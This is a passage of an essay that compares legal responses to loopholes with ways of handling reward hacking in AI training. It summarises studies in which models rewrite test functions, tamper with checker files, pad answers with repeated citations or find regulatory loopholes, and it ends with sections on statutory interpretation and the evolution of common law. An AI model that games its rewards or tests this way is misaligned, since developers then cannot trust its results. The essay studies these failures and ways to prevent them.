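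Correcting for q also has a strange effect: the better a person's legal argument, the more he would pay if it failed. If everyone who used a scheme faced a challenge, someone with a 90 percent chance of losing would owe 1.1 times the gain, while someone with a 20 percent chance would owe five times the gain. Evelyn Gregory, who persuaded the Board of Tax Appeals, would have owed a larger multiple than a taxpayer with no argument. A court could avoid this by correcting only for the chance of challenge, which gives m = 2 in the example, but the actor would still expect to keep 40.

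Courts are also limited in what they can collect. A defendant who has only 150 cannot pay 333. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. A multiple of 3.3 would fall within that limit, but a scheme with a 5 percent chance of being caught and condemned requires a multiple of 20.

### Why training cannot collect a reward back

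A model in training does not hold its rewards the way a company holds profits. Many of the experiments described below used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and the training software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Simplified, the change that one answer makes to the model's weights θ is

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(answer),

where η is a step size, A measures how far the reward was above or below the average, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable. Once the software has taken the step, the reward has done its work.

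If a developer later learns that the answer was a hack, she could recalculate the training step that rewarded it and subtract that step from the weights. But later steps started from the changed weights and used answers generated by the changed model, so the subtraction would not produce the model that would have existed without the hack.

A developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier. This erases the hack's effects, along with anything useful the model has learned since, but it does not remove the loophole. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, earned reward for solving programming problems but could also write its own version of the function that tested its answers. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09 percent of the time. In every run without an intervention, the model discovered the trick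 within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it on about 79 percent of evaluation problems. A developer who restarted such a run without changing anything should expect the model to learn the trick again.

The checkpoint may also be less clean than it looks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which a model could either find the right expression or alter the files that checked it. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of those had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. Models fine-tuned on this set almost never hacked at first, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a hacking rate of over 96 percent. Without the fine-tuning, that model did not learn to hack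 during reinforcement learning. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero even after fine-tuning, but a developer who tested the affected models just before reinforcement learning would have seen little wrong.

### Penalties on later episodes

The developer can instead keep the current weights and penalise hacks from then on. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected hack earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In the legal formula, this is certain detection with m below 1, so a hack keeps a quarter of the gain even under the largest penalty. All three penalties still reduced hacking to below 20 percent, and the larger ones reduced it more.

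This is probably because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. A hack worth 0.25 falls below average when other answers to the same problem earn 1, so training makes it rarer. If every other answer fails, the same hack is above average and becomes more common. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Hacking declined during training and later rebounded, and the rebound depended strongly on how scarce legitimate reward had been in between.

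The penalties did not remove all the hacking the model had learned. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, 3 percent of the original model's solutions that passed the visible tests showed hacking. Training without a penalty raised this to 38 percent, and the largest penalty reduced it to 15 percent.

*Steering RL Training* comes closer to plain disgorgement, because its penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer. When a perfect detector applied this penalty, hacking stayed at about 0 percent. This fits the formula, under which disgorgement is sufficient if detection is certain. When the researchers flipped some of the detector's labels to lower its accuracy to 90 percent, hacking averaged 15 percent, because one of the three runs learned to hack.

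Accuracy differs from d × q, though. A probe that read the model's internal activations was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet penalties based on it also kept hacking at 0 percent. Accuracy combines missed hacks with false alarms, and it does not show whether a detector misses hacks at random or always misses the same kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied detectors that always miss the same kind. Penalising the hacks these detectors caught led to a high rate of hacks that the detectors could not catch, much as a heavier fine can push a tax planner towards schemes that are harder to find. The paper instead proposes confining the unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that developers can remove after training, which is perhaps the closest this research comes to taking back a gain.

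### Deleting and relabelling hacked episodes

Deleting cheating episodes works best before the model has learned from them. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78 percent of problems without cheating, the best result of any condition they tried.

Deleting hacks as they appear during reinforcement learning is less secure. *Steering RL Training* also tested a perfect detector that excluded every hacked answer from the weight updates. The final hacking rate was 0.9 percent, slightly higher than with penalties, and it was slowly rising. The model kept writing its own test function in answers that were also correct. The experiment did not count these as hacks, so they stayed in the updates and earned reward.

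Fine-tuning on poorly filtered answers can leave a model less accurate than it was before training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) measured true accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. A model reached 48.4 percent when trained without a loophole, but only 5.7 percent when trained with one. Fine-tuning on answers selected by the paper's own detector recovered much of the loss. Accuracy was 15.4 percent when a rival detector selected the answers and 15.9 percent when they were selected at random, both below the 19.6 percent the model scored before any of this training.

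Training may make a model more likely to hack even when every hack has been removed from the data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, so a solution could pass every test only by including a special case for the incorrect one. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it did so 28 percent of the time. They discarded every hack, checked the remaining answers by hand, and trained the model on those answers with the instruction to cheat removed. It then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same type. Training on honest answers with the instruction left in reduced hacking.

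The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the retained examples included a mention of the test cases, and 32 percent included an intention to pass them, even though the code that followed was honest. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, but by less than ordinary training on honest answers did.

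The result is small, based on 146 training examples and essentially one task, and the researchers think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack. They did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would test their explanation directly. Still, the result shows that removing every bad outcome is not always enough to remove the tendency to hack.

Relabelling has a similar weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used the exploits found in one training run on a clinical task to train a new reward model, the network that scores answers. A model trained against the new scorer hacked it too, mostly in different ways.

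All of these methods also require knowing which episodes were hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the training record cannot show this, even if it contains every answer, score and weight update. If the automatic checker accepts a wrong answer, nothing in the record distinguishes it from a right one. The developer needs evidence from outside the record, as a court does when it hears witnesses.

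*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) aims to avoid the need for repair. Before learning from a new experience, the system forecasts how it would behave if it learned from that experience and how it would behave if it didn't. It rejects the experience if the comparison suggests reward hacking. In one game, this failed when the check began after a rock had been pushed into the goal area. The rock could not be moved out, so both forecasts looked the same.

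### Assets and dispositions

A legal remedy relies on a person's assets and ability to think ahead. Disgorgement takes a tax planner's money but may leave him just as inclined to look for loopholes. It changes his conduct, and that of people who are never sued, only to the extent that they expect to lose money and care about losing it. A training update changes a model's dispositions directly, without taking anything from it and whether or not it anticipated the penalty.

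This is why the result with perfect labels has no close legal counterpart. Training can make a model more likely to hack even when the model considers a hack and decides against it, whereas a taxpayer who decides against an abusive scheme owes nothing, and his having considered it is irrelevant to the remedy.

Court remedies and changes to training can both come into play when AI agents act in the world. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and the investor pitch to unsupervised AI agents. The agents might breach a website's terms or mislead investors, but they are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own. If a court does make her pay, the agents lose nothing. Knowing that such penalties exist might affect how the agents act, but the order itself changes their behaviour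 only if she retrains, restricts or replaces them.

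## How fixed training rewards are in practice

Developers often change a model's reward when they retrain it. People who compare reward hacking with legal loopholes tend to overlook this and assume that a designer writes the reward once and the system then finds a gap in it. That assumption is more accurate for some sources of reward than for others. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Source of the reward | Who can change the criterion | When | Does the change reach past episodes? |
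|---|---|---|---|
| A programmed test | The developer, and sometimes the model by tampering | Normally between runs; tampering happens during one | No |
| A frozen reward model | The developer, by collecting new ratings and training another | After the run | No |
| A reward model retrained between rounds | The developer, using people's ratings of newer answers | Between rounds | Only if the developer also restarts the model in training |
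| A reward patched after a hack | The developer, or software she has set up to do it | Between batches of attempts | No, though a hack caught before the weight update earns nothing |

### A programmed test

A programmed test is the most rigid of these rewards. The developer writes code that checks each answer, for example by running a submitted program on a list of test cases, and the same code scores every attempt until the training run ends.

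Even so, the criterion can change during the run if the model can reach it. *From Rebound to Remedy* points out that scoring by running code exposes the scoring environment to attack in a way that a separate reward model does not. The model in its coding experiment hacked by rewriting the tests, and nobody else changed the criterion. Tax planners can't rewrite the statutes that apply to them in this way.

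A test that the model can't touch may still be a poor measure. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to reason about Chinese court cases. Language models often invent statutes, so in one experiment the researchers supplemented the main rewards, which measured performance on the legal tasks, with a reward for genuine citations. The software compared each citation with a database of real statutes and gave the answer this score:

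citation reward = citations that match a real statute ÷ all citations.

The formula counts every mention of a citation, so a model can raise its score by repeating a real one. An answer with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.5. If the model repeats one of the real citations eight more times, the answer scores 10/12, or about 0.83, even though it still contains both invented citations.

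The model learned to do this when the reward stayed on throughout training. The second column of results below measures what the researchers cared about, how well the model applied statutes to cases.

| | Citation reward | Task score | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
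| Citation reward on a changing schedule | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

Under the changing schedule, the software tested the model on a separate set of cases at regular intervals. When the best score had barely improved over several tests in a row, the software switched off the citation reward and restored the model to its best checkpoint from the period when that reward was on. Training then continued on the main rewards. In the full version of the method, the software rotates through six extra rewards in this way.

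Restoring a checkpoint does undo training from past episodes, but the procedure is more like a sunset clause, which ends a law on conditions written into it, than a court. Hu and colleagues set the conditions for retirement before training began. The software never checked an answer to determine whether the reward was meant to encourage repeated citations. It detected only that progress had stopped, and by then the model had already picked up a little of the habit.

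The improvement in the task score was also small, at 0.014 over the starting point. In the full system, the average score across all tasks was 0.7786 when extra rewards were retired and restored, 0.7671 when they all stayed on, and 0.7684 without them. Retiring and restoring the extra rewards therefore raised the average slightly, while keeping them fixed did not raise it.

### A frozen reward model

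Some qualities, such as helpfulness, are hard to test with a program, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then freeze this model and use its predictions as the reward.

The raters, like a court, judge conduct that has already happened. But a court continues to hear new cases, while the raters judge an earlier model's answers and the reward model has to extrapolate from those judgements to everything the new model produces. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this as a key cause of reward hacking, because training moves the model's answers away from the kind on which the evaluator was reliable.

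In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a model is trained against a frozen reward model, an effect they called overoptimisation. Training improves the answers up to a point, after which the predicted score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers falls. Researchers now take this effect for granted, and much of the recent work examines what happens when the reward model changes.

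### A reward model retrained between rounds

To update the reward periodically, developers train the model for a while, collect people's ratings of its latest answers, retrain the reward model on those ratings, and start another round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a controlled benchmark, where they could compare each reward model with the preferences it was supposed to learn. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to those preferences. This is good evidence that later evaluation helps, at least where the ratings are sound and the preferences don't change.

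Retraining the evaluator doesn't undo what the model learned from the old one, however. Wolf and colleagues also varied the weights from which the model started each round, and with some of these choices it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, probably because a model carried over from an earlier round keeps the behaviour it learned there. A developer who wants the new criterion to apply to old episodes has to restart the model as well.

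The new ratings also need a reliable source. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that systems that generate their own reward signals often fail to produce a reliable evaluator and still need preference data from people. The survey also warns that the evaluator and the model can adapt to each other until they settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect. A court faces a similar risk if it hears only cases that the planners have prepared for it.

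### Patching the reward after a hack

Developers can also look for specific hacks during a run and change the reward in response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* automates this. One language model reads the answers produced in training, identifies emerging patterns of hacking and lists each one as a behaviour to penalise. A judge model then checks new answers for those behaviours. Training continues while the list is revised. A revised list applies from the next batch of answers, so the original reward for the answers that revealed the hack does not change.

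*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models made by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a process closer to adjudication. Before training, the developers had software agents try to hack the training environments and repaired those that proved hackable. During training, they audited the model's attempts for new tricks and used the findings to make further repairs. An automated grader also compared the attempts within a group. When it confirmed that one was a hack, it set that attempt's reward to zero and recalculated the group's average before the weight update.

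Because the ruling comes after the conduct but before the model has learned anything from it, nobody has to take back a gain. A tax authority would be in the same position if it reviewed every return before the taxpayer benefited from it.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training for both versions of the model. That figure leaves out any hacks that the grader, itself a model, missed.

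For a model that has already learned to hack, *IR³* (2026) proposes more training on a corrected reward. The method separates an estimated reward into a clean part and a part that reflects hacking. The developer can then train the model on the clean part alone, or subtract the hacking part as a penalty. In another version, the penalty rises automatically when hacking exceeds a set ceiling and eases when hacking falls. A version that takes less compute fine-tunes the model on its own clean answers and, like the others, teaches new behaviour on top of the old.

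Training rewards often change over a development project, and sometimes within a single run. They are much closer to fixed for any one episode, because developers usually set the criterion before the attempt and the reward is final once the weights have changed. The main exception is setting the reward for a confirmed hack to zero before the update, which requires an evaluator that can recognise the hack almost at once.

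### A simulated world with a legislature and no court

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows what patching can and cannot do when it is the only response to a loophole. Their test bed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations and built 20 around planted loopholes with the help of a language model. The other 20 are fictional versions of the planted-loophole systems, with magical academies and interstellar alliances in place of familiar institutions.

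Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model reads the regulation, the patches so far and the list of outcomes that earn or lose points, and writes six plans.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a list that the first model never sees, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns zero. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.
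4. The software updates the model's weights.
5. For each successful exploit, the software writes a patch and adds it to the regulation for the next round.

In the airline environment, a traveller earns points for arriving cheaply. One of the model's plans combined several tricks, including hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger books a cheaper flight to somewhere else with a layover in the city she wants, and gets off there. The plan recommended carry-on luggage because checked bags would go to the final stop. Over the years, airlines have changed their terms to stop tricks like these. The researchers listed ten such changes, and this plan matched nine of them.

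In the historical systems, the trained model matched 61.25 percent of the real amendments, and 90.85 percent of the strategies it found matched at least one amendment. Simple sampling from the untrained model matched 53.75 percent of the amendments. When the researchers showed the untrained model the growing list of patches without updating its weights, it matched 42.81 percent.

Among the other systems, training beat simple sampling on the 20 with planted loopholes (51.95 percent to 44.15 percent) but did worse on the fictional ones (52.10 percent to 60.60 percent). A language model can evidently find many loopholes before it is rewarded for finding them, and how much training helps depends on the kind of rules.

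The researchers multiplied every point deduction in the historical systems by up to 20. This delayed the first successful exploit but left the share of amendments matched roughly unchanged. The formula for legal remedies may explain this result, since a larger penalty has almost no effect when the chance of condemnation is close to zero. The deductions apply only to outcomes on the list, such as a suspended account, and a good loophole avoids those outcomes.

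Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical systems. The runs produced 219 distinct loopholes and 198 patches in total. New loopholes kept appearing until the end, but many were reworded versions of earlier ones. In the pharmaceutical patent and credit card systems, the model kept the underlying scheme and adapted its description to the language of the patches. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which prohibited the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

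The patches still helped somewhat. Scores mostly peaked early, and in the last round no plan passed in four of the five systems. Reworded schemes often survived on paper but did not succeed.

Real regulators rely on more than amendments. In the pharmaceutical system, the model's first patch matched a 2003 statute that limited how often a drug company could delay a generic competitor. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying off the market, which SocioHack matches to *FTC v. Actavis*. But *Actavis* was a judgment on a settlement the companies had signed seven years earlier, and the Supreme Court declined to ban such settlements. SocioHack represents the reform as a ban, written as one more sentence for the next round. The patch omits the two features that made *Actavis* a ruling, its application to past conduct and its attention to the particular deal.

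Adding a court would change the third step, so that a plan that complied with every patch could still earn zero for defeating the regulation's purpose. Suppose one plan in a group of six beats the best score so far and the other five are valid but ordinary. If the bonus for rank runs evenly from 1 down to 0, the winning plan earns 2, the group's average is about 1.08, and training makes that plan more likely. If a court disqualifies the plan and the software ranks the other five again, the plan earns 0 against an average of about 0.83, and training makes it less likely. A ruling that described how the scheme works might also cover the reworded versions that the patches missed.

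Liu and colleagues did not test such a court, so its effect is a conjecture. One of their results suggests that it would be hard to build from the same model. When they asked the model to review its own strategies, it identified only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. It did well when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but badly when the loophole lay in a procedural ambiguity or in the way institutions interact. A court that missed the same loopholes would probably steer training towards them. Timing would also matter, because a ruling issued after the fourth step would not change the model's weights.

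The researchers present the simulations as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage. The simulator and the scoring simplify how people exploit and repair institutions, and the list of past amendments covers only loopholes that regulators noticed. A language model decided which strategies matched which amendments. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but it can miss fine legal distinctions. The researchers tested several open-weight models but no closed frontier models. They also tried only defences that act on the model, such as self-review and changes to the training procedure, so the failure of those defences is weak evidence about human review or monitoring after deployment.

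### Interpreting written principles

Some developers write the criterion in ordinary language, which leaves more room for interpretation than a point system does. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its answers using a principle chosen at random, and later a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Those judgements supply the reward.

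The weights of a judging model, like those of any reward network, largely fix in advance how it will apply a principle such as choosing the response that is less risky for humanity. The principle looks like one of Kaplow's standards because nobody has worked out beforehand what it requires, and even the developers may not know how the model will apply it.

Judging models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 of Anthropic's principles and asked five language models whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of them, on equal treatment and on wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.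 A developer who replaces the judging model may therefore change the criterion being applied, even if its wording stays the same.

Legal systems limit this kind of variation. Courts follow precedent, higher courts review how lower courts interpret statutes, and legislatures leave records of what they intended. He et al. argue that AI training largely lacks equivalents, and they tested two partial substitutes.

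For the first, they told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They wrote 12 such methods, including a narrow one modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on purposive interpretation, and ten based on more specific rules that judges use. They measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. On the five principles they tested, having no prescribed method produced the highest disagreement or close to it. How much a given method helped depended on the principle.

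For the second, they rewrote the principles. A language model proposed new wording, and a judging model applied each version using all 12 methods. In one variant, the researchers trained the drafting model with a reward for agreement among the 12 readings and for staying close to the original text. The best revisions greatly reduced disagreement. For a principle about minimising threats to humanity, entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A single dissenter among 12 would produce roughly the starting figure.

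But a revision can increase agreement by requiring less. One original principle required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision says that an answer must not promote or condone them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. An answer that mentions torture neutrally would clearly satisfy the new text but perhaps not the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but this one seems to change the duty itself. The drafting model was rewarded for agreement, which is itself a proxy, and He et al. acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee fidelity to what the rule's author intended.

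Requiring judges to use the same method would make the law more predictable, but it similarly wouldn't show which reading is right. If every judge in Evelyn Gregory's case had been a textualist, they might all have ruled for her, and if all had followed Hand, they would have ruled against her.

Other researchers want the trained model itself to interpret as a judge does. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares training data to precedent because a model, like a judge, extends patterns from past examples to a new situation. Both need further guidance when several extensions fit equally well, and Caputo looks for it in two theories of law. In Ronald Dworkin's theory, judges interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, which Caputo connects with Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein's theory emphasises analogies between particular cases, which suggests training models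 on collections of decided examples.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey work of both kinds and add methods based on textualism. They caution that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgements that reasoning from principle or precedent requires.

These proposals give the model a different role from the one in the loophole comparison, where a reward hacker resembles the taxpayer and not, like Caputo's model, the judge. One model can fill both roles, since a model that reads its own instructions by their purpose might avoid breaking the vase even with no court to punish it. During training, though, a separate evaluator decides which readings earn reward. If that evaluator goes only by the wording, training gives the model little incentive to learn any other way of reading.

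## How the meaning of a statute changes over time

A statute, like a principle given to a judge model, can be applied differently over time even though its wording stays the same. Judges retire, society changes, and legislatures pass related laws, so later courts may read the same words differently from earlier ones.

A statute can keep its original meaning but produce new results because the world has changed. *The Meaning of Sex* calls this societal dynamism. For example, a law that requires licence plates on every "vehicle" will cover machines that nobody had built when it passed. Linguistic dynamism is a change in the meaning of the words themselves. In 1925, Congress exempted certain transport workers' "contracts of employment" from a statute on arbitration. Today the phrase suggests employees only, but in *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019) the Supreme Court found that the phrase had included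 independent contractors in 1925, and applied the older meaning in a truck driver's favour.

### Eskridge's theory of ageing statutes

In *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, the American law professor Eskridge (1987) made the best-known argument for letting courts update statutes. He proposed that judges consider the text, the expectations and compromises of the legislature that enacted it, and how the statute and its circumstances have changed since. He gave no formula for combining them. A clear and recent text normally decides the case. Later developments count for more when the wording is general, the statute is old and circumstances have changed a great deal.

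*Just Do It! Eskridge's Critical Pragmatic Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (Michell, 1996), a review of the book that grew out of the article, explains why a statute's age matters. Every statute has gaps, because legislators overlook some situations and leave others vague to get a bill passed. Over time, legislatures repeal related laws and add new ones, and people do things the drafters never considered. These changes widen the old gaps and open new ones, while the evidence of what the drafters wanted stays the same.

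*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) fits the theory well. The tax code exempted organisations run for religious, charitable or educational purposes. Bob Jones University was plainly religious and educational, but it forbade interracial dating. Until 1970 the tax authority had exempted private schools that discriminated by race. The Supreme Court held that an exempt organisation must not violate established public policy, and by 1983 all three branches of government had condemned racial discrimination in education. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, agreed with the policy but thought that only Congress could add such a condition.

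Eskridge also claims that courts already work this way, whatever they say about their methods. According to Michell, Eskridge's book supports this with a detailed study of how federal courts handled injunctions against striking workers between the Civil War and the New Deal. In Eskridge's account, most new readings start with private parties, agencies and lower courts, which choose a reading partly by guessing how the bodies above them will respond.

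### Legislative supremacy and fixed meaning

Critics object that this turns judges into legislators. D'Amato (1996), in *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, argues that legislators write general rules for the future, and voters can remove them for those rules, while judges look back to find the law that existed when a dispute arose. People who planned around that law lose out if a court later replaces it, because they had no fair notice of the change.

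His main example is *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987). A Florida school board dismissed Gene Arline, an elementary school teacher, after several relapses of tuberculosis. A 1973 statute protected any "otherwise qualified handicapped individual" from dismissal because of a handicap. The Supreme Court held that a person with a contagious disease could count as handicapped, and it sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Arline was otherwise qualified. That court found that she had posed no threat to her pupils and told the board to reinstate her or pay her $768,724. D'Amato complains that the justices expanded a statute they liked and left the law less certain. The complaint about certainty is fair. But *Arline* is weak evidence about how courts update old laws, because the statute was only 14 years old and the Court's reading was consistent with its wording.

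D'Amato also denies that a statute has a policy for judges to advance. Opposing lobbies shape a bill, and he imagines doctors supporting the 1973 statute because patients with jobs can pay for treatment, while manufacturers oppose it. On this view, as on Judge Eid's view of the tax code, the enacted words are a compromise, and a judge who extends them gives one side more than it won.

Eskridge concedes that a court should follow a clear text supported by clear legislative history, even if society has since changed. But where the text is unclear, he argues, the critics have no neutral alternative. In one traditional method, the judge imagines what the enacting legislature would have wanted had it thought of the problem, which Michell describes as "far more imaginative than reconstructive". Eskridge also argues that legislatures can reverse any reading of a statute they dislike. Michell adds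 that if it is undemocratic for judges to update a law, it is also somewhat undemocratic for a legislature that left office generations ago to keep governing people who never voted for it.

The concession about clear texts matters less than it seems, because judges often disagree about whether a text is clear. As Michell notes, their view of the right result influences that judgement. Eskridge also wants courts to protect disadvantaged groups and to stop lobbies from eroding statutes passed in the public interest, but he doesn't say what a judge should do when these aims conflict.

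Vermeule, in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation and the Institutional Turn*, accepts that Eskridge refuted the conceptual case for sticking to the text, but he identifies a gap in the replies. Judges who stick to the text might still make fewer or less harmful mistakes than judges who try to update it, and whether they do is largely an empirical question. History doesn't settle the dispute either, because, as Basile (2026) notes in *Old Textualism, New Juristocracy*, scholars still disagree about whether early American judges believed they had the power to adjust statutes to fit the purposes behind them.

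### Bostock and the words of 1964

Judges can appear to update a statute without accepting Eskridge's theory. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" a person's sex. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock from his child welfare job soon after he joined a gay softball league. Until 2017, every federal appeals court to consider the question had held that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation.

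In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the ban on sex discrimination in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects gay and transgender workers. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said he was applying the words as people would have understood them in 1964. He reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a cause of his dismissal, because he would have kept his job if he had been a woman. Gorsuch acknowledged that the legislators of 1964 might not have expected this result, but he held that their expectations could not override what they had enacted.

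The dissenters also relied on the text. Justice Alito argued that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood discrimination because of sex to include discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity, and he accused the majority of updating the statute while claiming to be textualist. Justice Kavanaugh argued that the majority had combined the literal meanings of separate words and missed the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Hand had used that kind of argument in *Gregory* to reject a taxpayer's literal reading.

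*Faces of Formalism* offers one explanation of how textualists could divide like this. Some people value fidelity to the original source of law, others value a predictable method that constrains the judge, and these two goals can lead to different rulings. Gorsuch applied an established test of causation regardless of the result, while Alito wanted evidence of how the original audience would have read the sentence.

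Judge Richard Posner had reached the same result as the majority in 2017, but more candidly. Concurring in *Hively v. Ivy Tech*, the first federal appeals decision to extend Title VII to sexual orientation, he wrote that judges should admit they were giving the statute a meaning its authors would not have accepted. The result and the employer's position are the same whether Posner or Gorsuch was right, but Posner's view implies that the court changed the criterion, while Gorsuch's implies that the criterion had been the same since 1964 and lower courts had misapplied it for half a century.

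### Loper Bright and the power to change a reading

Agencies interpret most regulatory statutes before any court does. *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in the Administrative State* argues that they have to interpret them dynamically, because their job is to carry out statutes under current conditions. For 40 years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) allowed this by requiring American courts to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the agency had previously read the statute another way.

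The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to use their own judgement on questions of law, and that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed at enactment. Courts may still give weight to an agency's expertise. If Congress has delegated a decision to the agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within its authority. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress would usually prefer an expert agency to fill the gaps in a technical statute.

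Lower courts have since rejected some agency readings and upheld others. The Fifth Circuit did both within three weeks under the same labour statute. In August 2024 it struck down a rule limiting when employers could pay tipped workers a lower wage. A trial court had upheld that rule under *Chevron*. In September it upheld a rule setting a minimum salary for workers exempt from overtime pay, because Congress had expressly told the Labor Department to "define and delimit" that exemption.

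Net neutrality shows the effect on drift more clearly. The Federal Communications Commission can impose strict duties on internet providers only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under a 1996 statute. The Commission decided in 2015 that it was, reversed itself in 2017 and reversed again in 2024, as control of the White House passed between the parties. Under *Chevron*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and the 2017 positions. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright*, decided for itself that broadband is not a telecommunications service, and struck down the 2024 order. A new administration can't change that reading just by having the Commission reinterpret the statute.

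This makes the law steadier but not necessarily more accurate. If the Sixth Circuit misread the 1996 statute, its error will now last until a higher court or Congress corrects it.

### Whether litigation weeds out bad rules

Economists have given reasons to expect that courts correct errors over time. Most of these reasons concern common law, the rules that judges develop through their own decisions. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traces one explanation to separate 1977 articles by George Priest and Paul Rubin. On this account, inefficient rules, which leave people worse off overall than an available alternative would, give the people who lose under them more reason to sue. Courts therefore reconsider bad rules more often than good ones, and good rules last longer even if no judge is trying to find them.

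Suppose people challenge a bad rule in 30 percent of years and a good one in 10 percent, and a court hearing a challenge picks between the two rules by tossing a coin. Each year, a bad rule then has a 15 percent chance of being replaced by the good one, and a good rule has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by the bad one. In the long run, the good rule is in force 75 percent of the time. But if judges favour the bad rule in four cases out of five, the chances become 6 and 8 percent, and the good rule is in force only about 43 percent of the time. This process also fails if the people a bad rule hurts don't sue. For example, a tax loophole may cost each of millions of taxpayers only a few cents, too little to sue over, while everyone using it wants to keep it.

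Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, assume that judges are biased. In their model, a judge who dislikes a precedent can distinguish it, with some extra effort, by holding that a further fact makes the new case different. For example, if the rule is that owners always pay when their dogs bite, a judge who sympathises with owners might add that they owe nothing if the victim provoked the dog. He acts out of bias, but provocation is relevant, and the law now takes account of it. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that such changes improve the law on average, because judges with different views offset one another's biases and each distinction makes the law more precise.

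The result depends on judges building on precedents. In a companion paper from the same year, *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer modeled judges who could replace one rule with another, and found that the law became unstable and rarely settled on the efficient rule.

### The economic loss rule

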